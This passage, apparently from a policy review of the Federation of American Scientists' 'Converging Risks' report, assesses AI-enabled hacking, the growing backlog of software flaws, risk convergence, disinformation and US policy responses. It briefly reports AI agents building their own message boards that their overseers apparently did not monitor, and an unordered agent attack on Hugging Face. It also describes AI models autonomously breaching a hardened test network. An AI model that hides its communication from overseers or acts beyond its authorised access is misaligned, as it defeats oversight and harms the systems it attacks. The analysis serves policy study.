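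Speeding up only some stages of an attack has a limited effect on its total length. If an attack takes 20 days, ten of them spent on the early stages, and AI makes those stages ten times faster, the attack still takes 11 days. But a gang that scouts faster can approach many more targets. Stephenson uses Google DeepMind's distinction between AI that makes attackers more skilled, AI that lets them work on a larger scale, and AI agents that carry out several stages by themselves. He wrote in 2025 that people still had to supervise models closely and correct their errors.

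That soon went out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can finish with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded that trend. Over the sixteen and a half months from the workshop to December 2026, tasks would become about four times as long at the slower rate and about eleven times as long at the faster one.

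### The balance between attack and defence

The offence–defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to do a given amount of harm with those a defender needs to prevent it. Stephenson explains that governments should want a new ability to spread quickly if it favours defence, and have more reason to restrict it if it favours attack. It is hard to judge which side AI that finds software flaws favours, because both can use the same tool.

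Defenders own their code and can search it for flaws before attackers do, which can offset the attackers' apparent advantage of needing only one flaw when defenders must repair them all. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the company that makes it runs a tool that finds 90 of them and repairs those 90 before anyone else has the tool. If the tool always misses the same ten, an attacker who runs it later finds nothing. If it misses different flaws each time, the attacker finds about nine of the ten that remain. But the company can also run it again, which would leave about one flaw, and a third run would probably leave none.

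All this assumes that the company repairs the flaws it finds. If it had repaired only five by the time the attacker got the tool, he would find about 85.

One flaw is also rarely enough for a whole attack. An intruder still has to get through the later stages, where defenders need to notice him only once. If he has an independent 80 per cent chance of escaping notice at each of the seven stages, he completes the attack 21 per cent of the time. AI could help defenders detect intruders as well as help intruders hide.

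Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless thinks AI will help attackers more, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This is plausible. An attacker loses little if his agent crashes a machine, but a hospital's defensive agent could harm patients by shutting down the wrong one, so the hospital will want a person to approve each step. The memo quotes research that found the field too varied for a single answer about which side benefits more, and later evidence has been mixed.

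### The AI Security Institute's hardest test

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong security and that its designers had not planted a way in. The models had to find one without human help. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model, was the first to finish an easier test on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

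*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

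The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of about 78 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. This uncertainty hardly matters when each attempt costs $168, since $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. OpenAI's models ran without the safeguards that apply in public use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's other caveats. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about whether AI can find a way through a well-built network but very little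 about whether it would escape notice. Some omissions made the test harder for the models. Zero Energy had none of the old, neglected equipment found in most real networks, and a skilled person guiding the model might have improved its results.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the company's highest level of danger in this field. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, gives a reason for caution about the first. In Irregular's challenges, which involve finding unknown flaws in real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those rated hard, up from 17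 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite".

Defenders can use the same ability. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to have a model attack the company's network, and then close the routes the model found. Whether this would give defenders the advantage depends on how fast they could make the repairs.

### More flaws than people can repair

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with 48,150 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a different tracker, which counted slightly fewer flaws than VulnCheck in 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. On one academic test, language models found under 20 per cent of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's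 *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The workshop participants were right that defenders would use AI to find flaws, but they were too hopeful about repairs. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software projects early access to its Mythos model to search their own code. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger in early November marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

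Most of Anthropic's findings had not even got that far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. The reviewers had checked 1,368 of the 6,376 since 26 August, while the models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. At that pace, the reviewers would need over four years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing else.

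VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that Anthropic is overwhelming volunteers with reports of little value. The ledger recorded only 15 new fixes in two months. Anthropic now also offers free scans to projects that ask for them, which VulnCheck says leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

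The ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Many reports were also recent. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) lists only 2,096 flaws waiting for a fix in early September, and that number more than doubled in two months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count of 629 patched out of 5,087, though that still leaves seven out of eight reported flaws without a confirmed repair.

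### The PHP emergency

A software fix works only once people install it. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

Word had leaked early. Anyone running a website had to install the fix before attackers worked out how to use the flaws, and many feared that AI would help the attackers do so first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell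 exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

Defenders did fairly well in this case, because they found the flaws first and had a fix ready within the danger period. But PHP is well known, and its emergency made the news. An obscure component with one part-time maintainer would get neither a quick fix nor the publicity that makes people install it. Five days without reports of mass attacks is also a short time, since intruders can stay hidden for months.

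### What the counts say about harm

Attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. If the share holds, a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. This calculation is shaky, however. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, since the published count has grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue the official numbers.

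The list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cyber security agency, avoids that problem. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the list by 27 November, 45 per cent more than the 224 it gives for 2025. Exploitation appears to have risen, but by less than discovery.

None of these figures measures damage, which can range from a lost afternoon at one firm to the exposure of millions of people. They also leave out phishing, which needs no software flaw, and they don't measure what AI contributed to an attack. In September 2026, sensors run by the Shadowserver Foundation recorded attackers still trying flaws published in 2017 and 2018, which they did not need AI to discover.

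Reports from officials come closer to measuring harm, and they changed during the autumn. In September there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of repairs. Early in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise, but experts had still not seen exploitation of weaknesses grow as fast as their discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but it gave no figure. It added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the attackers' tools gave them no new abilities (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

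The workshop's description of attackers has therefore held up better than its assumptions about AI. Attackers still use familiar methods, only faster, more cheaply and against more targets. The NCSC's account does not show the predicted shift from exploiting software flaws to deception, though an account of break-ins would contain little evidence of fraud. The memo's criticism of incentives has also held up. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

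AI agents have also broken into real companies during tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Good routine security would have stopped many of these intrusions and would probably stop many of the attacks the NCSC describes.

### How much time restricted access buys

In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying and restricting broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers, while strengthening AI for defence. Project Glasswing takes roughly this approach. The policy can work only for a limited time because anyone can download the weights of open-weight models. Users can train away these models' safeguards and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them or cut off their access.

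Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). AISI had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, anyone will be able to download a model as skilled at hacking as Astra by about May or June 2027.

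The lag could be longer, because the estimates describe past models. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. But models may gain hacking skill even if their developers don't aim for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, which every developer wants.

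Attackers may also get hold of a restricted model sooner. The NCSC mentions people who illegally resell access to AI models, as well as cheap open models. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would end the delay at once. The memo's third preparatory paper, by Hamza Chaudhry, cites a RAND study that identified 38 ways to steal or compromise weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data centre. His remedies include isolated networks, chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, and a rule that two people must approve any export. Participants accepted that such measures would be costly and slow the companies' work, and doubted that companies would adopt enough of them voluntarily.

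Restricting access to the tool also hurts defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small program, or a town that runs its own water supply, is less likely than Microsoft to be on a list of trusted users. These defenders are also the least able to catch up once everyone has the tool.

So access limits give defenders perhaps half a year with each new model, and less if the weights leak. Seven months into Glasswing, the ledger listed 217 repairs, about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 12 per cent by the higher count. Defenders would gain more from the next delay if some of the money for finding flaws went to the people who check reports, write repairs and install them.

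## The claim that the risks converge

The nuclear, biological and cyber fields each have their own experts, defences and history of accidents. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists argues that AI is connecting these fields. The paper describes a shift "from domain-specific risk to system-level risk", in which disasters come less often from one identifiable fault and more often from interactions among systems, institutions and people.

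The thesis contains four claims: that AI acts in many fields at once, that people can apply an ability built in one field to another, that a failure in one field spreads to others, and that institutions organised by field will miss all this. Someone could accept the first two claims and reject the last two.

The same handful of AI models are used to write code, advise novices in biology and help military staff choose targets. This does not show that a danger in one field affects the others, since electricity and the internet also reached every field.

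There is good evidence that AI abilities carry over from one task to another. The UK AI Security Institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming. In 2022, researchers at a company that used AI to look for new drugs changed their program to favor toxic molecules instead of harmless ones. Within six hours it had designed 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The experiment showed that a tool for designing drugs can also design poisons, but nobody made any of the molecules, so it did not show that the tool can produce weapons.

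The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence*, an earlier policy page, divides such risks into "convergence by technology" and "convergence by security environment" but defines neither. Its examples suggest that the first means two technologies combining, as when a design program helps someone to make a pathogen. The second seems to mean that AI changes the circumstances in which two sides face each other, but not their weapons, as when AI-made disinformation pushes nuclear powers towards war. Most of the institute's examples pair AI with one other field. FAS also claims that the other fields become linked to one another, but it held most of its workshops field by field, so they did little to examine that claim.

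### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released malicious software, later named NotPetya, to cripple Ukrainian organisations. The hackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used to report their taxes. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, explain that NotPetya then spread without human help, using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but NotPetya could steal passwords from one computer that lacked the fix and use them to enter others that had it.

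It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian branches. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. The company had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to a case study by Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022). The drug company Merck could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

An attack on Ukrainian tax software therefore disrupted American public health without any use of AI. Since failures can already spread between fields this way, the thesis needs AI to make the spread more frequent or more severe. We can't tell from NotPetya whether it will, but it plausibly could, by helping attackers or by leading thousands of organisations to depend on the same model, much as firms in Ukraine depended on M.E.Doc.

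FAS repeats the usual estimate that NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, which together lost about $1.8 billion. Those companies' customers lost about $7.3 billion, four times as much, and the customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The researchers found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. The affected firms used their cash and borrowed from banks, which let them keep up investment and employment.

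Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, could trace only $4.9 billion of the $10 billion in losses usually attributed to NotPetya, and argues that the world "easily absorbed" the loss. His tally leaves out losses to customers, so it does not show that the $10 billion estimate is too high. Even $10 billion, though, was only about 0.01 per cent of the world's output that year, and the US government responded with sanctions and criminal charges, not force. NotPetya affected several fields but did not come close to being a global risk as FAS uses the term.

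The case gives mixed support to the claim about institutions. No official responsible for vaccines would have been watching Ukrainian tax software. But Merck borrowed doses from the CDC's stockpile, which helped even though nobody had foreseen the cause of the shortage. The United Nations University makes a similar claim to FAS's, that the multilateral system has "limited tools" to anticipate the risks of AI converging with other technologies, but lack of foresight matters less where institutions have reserves.

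### From a blackout to a military strike

*Converging Risks* warns that disinformation could accompany a cyberattack and influence decisions about escalation. Suppose two countries are in a dispute over an island. Hackers cut power to a port city with a naval base. Within an hour, AI-made videos appear to show missiles hitting the port. Officers at headquarters cannot reach the base by phone, so they believe the videos and order a strike on the other country's ships.

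Some of these steps have happened separately. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours without using AI. An AI system doing the same is still conjecture, though the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks make it more plausible.

An AI-generated video also fooled an ambassador, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. It was one of hundreds that spread on the social network X during a conflict. An officer who asked a chatbot to check such a video might get little help. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports tests by the Brennan Center in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

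In the case of the Chinese ship, the US military also prepared to act on a false report written with AI, though that report came from its own side. The mistaken strike in the example and any escalation from it to nuclear weapons are conjecture, and no known case includes all the steps.

The danger of the sequence depends on how much each step raises the chance of the next. Suppose that in a serious crisis, a blackout, commanders believing a false report of an attack, and commanders ordering a mistaken strike each have a one in ten chance of happening. If these events are independent, all three happen in one crisis in 1,000. But if a blackout raises the chance that commanders believe the report to four in ten, because they cannot check it, and believing it raises the chance of a strike to three in ten, all three happen in 12 crises in 1,000. A blackout could also make commanders suspicious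 of whatever they hear next, which would lower the chance that they believe the report. The convergence thesis holds only if the first effect is larger, and FAS offers no measurement of either.

### AI-made disinformation

FAS includes information manipulation among its worst cases, although it held no workshop on the subject. It worries less about any single fake than about a gradual loss of trust, which could weaken elections and distort leaders' judgement in a crisis. It concedes that such effects are "diffuse and difficult to measure".

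The volume is certainly growing. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million in the 2026 US midterm campaign, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. Not all of these advertisements were necessarily false. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed website that published much more after it adopted AI and remained as persuasive as before. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 invented news stories. Legitimate outlets published some of them, as Ahmed recounts.

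In experiments, AI can change people's minds. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes two studies in which conversations with a chatbot moved people's views on a political issue by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their views of candidates by several points less. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that one recent study found chatbots more effective than video or television advertisements. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most voters will not choose to argue with a campaign's chatbot. The commentary notes that the average persuasive effect of a real American campaign is often zero.

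Real elections have shown smaller effects than many people feared. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the elections of 2024 and found that traditional sources of influence had mattered more than AI. In Hungary's 2026 election, the governing party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content more than any party in the EU had before, and lost. *Hungary's 2026 Election* (Krekó, Demény and colleagues) reported a survey of 1,000 people shortly before the vote, in which 73 per cent had seen AI-generated content on social media and 37 per cent said manipulated content had fooled them at some point. The defeat doesn't prove that the AI-generated content had no effect, since Fidesz might have lost by more without it. After the American midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed AI's effectiveness as an open question.

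Much false content also does little harm. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked and thought might involve AI. They judged that 46 could contribute to substantive harm, such as riots or fraud, and that 66 had little or no potential to do so. In 24 of those 66 cases, this was because too few people believed the claim. The study rated potential harm, not harm that had occurred. The fact-checkers were certain of AI's involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases.

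These studies are about the public, but the outcome of a crisis could depend on a few officials with little time to decide. A fake that 99 per cent of viewers reject can still start the chain of events described above if the remaining 1 per cent includes an officer whose decision matters. Research on elections therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI is about to control voters, but little evidence about its effects in a crisis.

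The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* summarises a review of experiments with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people found AI-written text more credible, while they had become more sceptical of deepfakes and other false images. The finding about text may be the most relevant for officials, because they get much of their information from written reports, like the one about the Chinese ship. Correct information worked best when people received it before the falsehood, and the effect of labels varied widely. Krekó and colleagues also think advance warnings helped in Hungary.

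### Objections to the thesis

A critic could complain that nothing would count as evidence against convergence, because an AI accident that spreads to another field confirms the thesis, while one that doesn't leaves open that the next might. The UK government's *Securing converged technologies* (2025), which draws on research with 20 experts, discusses how hard it can be even to say what counts as convergence. FAS could reply with a prediction, for instance that incidents involving AI will spread to a second field more often than incidents without it. The record of 2026 supports this only weakly, and one year is too short to settle the matter. The attack on Hugging Face and the PHP emergency stayed mostly within computing, while the false report about the ship spread to another field.

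Another doubt is whether the joint risk is much greater than the sum of its parts. Two events can do more harm together than separately, but the joint risk is important only if something makes them coincide. Suppose a region's hospitals have 1,000 spare beds. An outbreak that needs 900 causes no shortage, and neither does a cyberattack that closes 400. If they happen together, 300 patients have no bed. But if each lasts one calendar month and comes once in ten years, they will fall in the same month by chance only about once in 1,200 years.

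An attacker can make two disasters coincide by striking during the first. In May 2021 a criminal gang crippled the computers of Ireland's health service during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI might also be a common cause if it made both outbreaks and cyberattacks more frequent. Doubling the frequency of each would make chance overlaps four times as common, or once in 300 years. So the objection is right about unrelated accidents, but weak where an enemy can exploit one disaster to worsen another.

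Work across all fields could also do damage by taking money and attention from expert bodies that function well. A nuclear safety inspector who spends half the week in meetings about AI has less time for inspections. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, 2025), which FAS cites for its account of system-level risk, provides the best reply. It recommends "institutional modularity", which would keep specialised bodies separate but able to work together. *AI and resilience*, an editorial that discusses the paper, adds that nobody can design resilience "from a single vantage point". Neither work tests the idea, but one small example from NotPetya supports it: the advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its computer systems were not fully integrated. Institutions that share warnings without merging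 might contain their own failures in the same way.

### New risks or old ones

In its August 2026 summary of the project, the Federation of American Scientists says that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks. Tests of AI hacking and the surge in published software flaws are good evidence for the changes in speed and scale, at least in computing. The message boards that OpenAI's agents built for themselves are a striking example of added complexity. The convergence thesis depends most on interaction, which has the least evidence. The Federation also writes in the summary that AI has "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons, a claim that goes well beyond what the nuclear workshops established.

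In the article, Angela Kellett calls AI a "force multiplier" across risks, a phrase that covers existing dangers but leaves out entirely new ones. *Converging Risks* is more careful. It says AI is not currently creating new categories of harm but more capable systems may "generate entirely novel threats", a possibility it discusses little.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the difference matters, because the harm was familiar but nobody had ordered it. An official who thought of AI only as a multiplier would strengthen existing nuclear, biological and cyber defences, but might not assign anyone to watch for systems that act on their own.

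## The recommendations and what has come of them

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) starts its recommendations in *Converging Risks* with the US government's own ability to understand AI and act on it, because it thinks none of the others can work without that. It calls this ability the foundation and groups its other measures into five "pillars". The table gives one measure from each pillar, the factor of risk it would mainly lower, and who would have to act.

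| Part | Example of a measure | What it would mainly lower | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation: government capacity | A reserve corps of AI experts who already have security clearance | Threat, vulnerability and consequence | Congress and federal agencies |
| Testing and early warning | Tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves | Uncertainty about all three | AI companies, which have the figures, and an office to check them |
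| Models and computing power | Protection of model weights that gets stricter as models get stronger | Threat | AI companies, or Congress if it wants to compel them |
| Deployment | A national hub for reports of AI failures and near misses | Vulnerability | Congress and the organisations that build or use AI |
| Advantage to defence | Early access to strong models for vetted defenders | Vulnerability | AI companies |
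| Resilience | Exercises that rehearse an AI-driven cyberattack or a loss of control | Consequence | Federal agencies, states, and the operators of hospitals and utilities |

### What each part would take

The foundation depends heavily on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce. FAS wants CAISI to have enough staff to test new models quickly and independently of their developers. It also wants the reserve corps because a crisis moves faster than federal hiring. FAS cites a partnership on nuclear safeguards between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, as an example of good cooperation with industry. Anthropic described that partnership in August 2025. Six months later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, so such arrangements can be fragile.

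Early warning costs less than most of the other recommendations, but it only helps if somebody acts on it. FAS warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials watch figures that never lead to a decision. A rule could prevent this by, for instance, requiring that government testers get access to a company's models within 30 days once AI does half of the company's research. FAS doesn't specify which figures should trigger action. It also wants methods for turning test results into estimates of risk, since a budget office can learn little from a model's score on a virology exam until someone works out how many more people could make a weapon.

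The recommended controls on AI models include limits on advanced chips, research into removing dangerous knowledge from trained models, and written safety plans from developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require some transparency of this kind. FAS regards these state laws as a way to gather evidence, not as finished templates for a federal law. It concedes that technical controls are brittle because people can bypass them or use open-weight models that lack them.

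FAS wants stricter rules for deploying AI where mistakes would do more harm. An office assistant would face few requirements, while a program that helps choose targets would need independent tests, records of its actions and a fallback that staff had practised. A human reviewer would count as a safeguard only if they had enough time, information, authority and training to overrule the machine. The analyst with 36 seconds for each target would not qualify. Such rules would slow down some useful systems, and someone would have to decide which uses are high-risk.

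To favour defenders, FAS suggests spreading low-risk defensive tools widely, managing access to riskier ones, and limiting the most dangerous abilities to trusted defenders. It wants regular reviews so that restrictions end when they are no longer useful. Choosing whom to trust is difficult because a company that picks its own customers could call them defenders. FAS asks how to prevent such favouritism.

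Resilience covers backup systems, disease surveillance, crisis communications and ways to shut down or roll back AI systems. Better security for hospitals and power companies would be worth having even if attackers never used AI, which is why FAS calls it a "no-regrets" investment. It is probably the most expensive item on the list, because the weak points are spread across thousands of organisations. FAS adds that governments should not use resilience as an excuse to tolerate dangers they could prevent.

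The booklet for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists rearranges this material into a foundation and six numbered recommendations. It separates testing from early warning and calls for a small set of indicators tied to "decision points". It does not mention computing power, although limits on chips come first among the technical measures in the full report. It also leaves out the channels for sharing warnings with other governments. It goes further than the full report in suggesting that CAISI should "lead or own" many of the controls on powerful models. The full report lists several places where the government's capacity could sit, including the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies.

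### Two measures and three views

The booklet says its recommendations "are designed to hold across different views of AI's future." *Converging Risks* is more cautious, saying that the value of each pillar depends on which view is right and that its measures mostly suit a future somewhere between normal technology and autonomous power. If AI is a mirage, FAS would prioritize careful procurement and resistance to hype.

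Incident reporting is a good test of the booklet's claim because people with different views of AI would each have a reason to support it. A sceptic would like a public record of products that fail to do what their vendors promised. Someone who sees AI as normal technology would compare incident reporting with the way airlines learn from near misses. Someone who sees AI as an autonomous power would want early signs of systems that evade their limits.

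Their agreement would end soon after the hub opened, when they had to choose which reports to investigate. Suppose it received 5,000 reports a year and had the staff to investigate 100. The sceptic would choose cases of fraud and wrongful decisions, and the second person would choose failures in hospitals and armed forces. The third would choose the few cases in which a system had worked around its controls, even if nobody was hurt.

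They would also disagree about what a company has to report. OpenAI's agents had been using their improvised message boards since May, and the boards caused a breakdown days before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses might have led an outsider to ask what the agents were telling one another, but only if OpenAI had recognised the breakdown as a near miss. A rule that covered only harm to customers would not have applied.

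The three camps disagree much sooner over limits on access to strong models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview this year on the grounds that it was "too powerful to share with the general public". The UK AI Security Institute's tests make that claim hard to dismiss as advertising, at least for hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a small group. They might accept giving defenders a head start of a few months with a fixed end, but not a permanent list of approved users.

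Believers in autonomous power might support the limits but still think they fail to address the main danger. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the July incident were copies of a model that OpenAI used only internally, so no restriction on customers would have stopped them. Believers would want stronger containment inside the laboratory, and some would want development to stop.

The booklet's claim therefore holds best for measures that produce information or repair known weaknesses. It is much weaker for measures that deny someone a tool, because people will accept that restriction only if they believe the danger is real.

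### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

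The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

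Some of this resembles what FAS recommended. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is a fair description of what went wrong at Hugging Face. An outside auditor is also better placed than an employee to say that a control does not work.

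FAS wanted a public body to test models independently, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants follow standards the company did not write and can lose their licences. The AI auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. The statement calls these standards "internal", which suggests that the companies will write them. The deadlines are promises, so a company that missed one would not be breaking the law. None of the December deadlines covers reporting incidents to the government or how hospitals and armies use AI.

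CAISI could fill part of this gap if Congress gave it the means. FAS notes that the administration's July 2025 AI plan also favoured a stronger testing function. In February 2026 Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced a bill that would establish the office in law. Without such a law, a later administration could shrink or close it.

### The bills in Congress

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor advanced AI. The booklet recommends CAISI for this work. In September the sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

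The recommendations had little prospect of action in Congress before the November elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, and President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window before the elections "essentially shut". On 1 October a Republican objection blocked another AI safety bill, which Senator Mark Warner supported (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

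Other proposals overlap with the pillars. A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" that a person can operate, which resembles FAS's call for emergency shutdown mechanisms. Senate negotiators drafted a broader bill that would require AI companies to take care to prevent harm and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also override state AI laws. If the bill overrode the laws in California and New York, the federal government would gain more power to stop a dangerous model but might lose the evidence that FAS hopes those states will collect.

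Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would forbid military AI to decide by itself to kill someone, to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The first two prohibitions are close to the limits that Anthropic tried to keep in its Pentagon contract. In early December Slotkin went far beyond her bill and called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data centre construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

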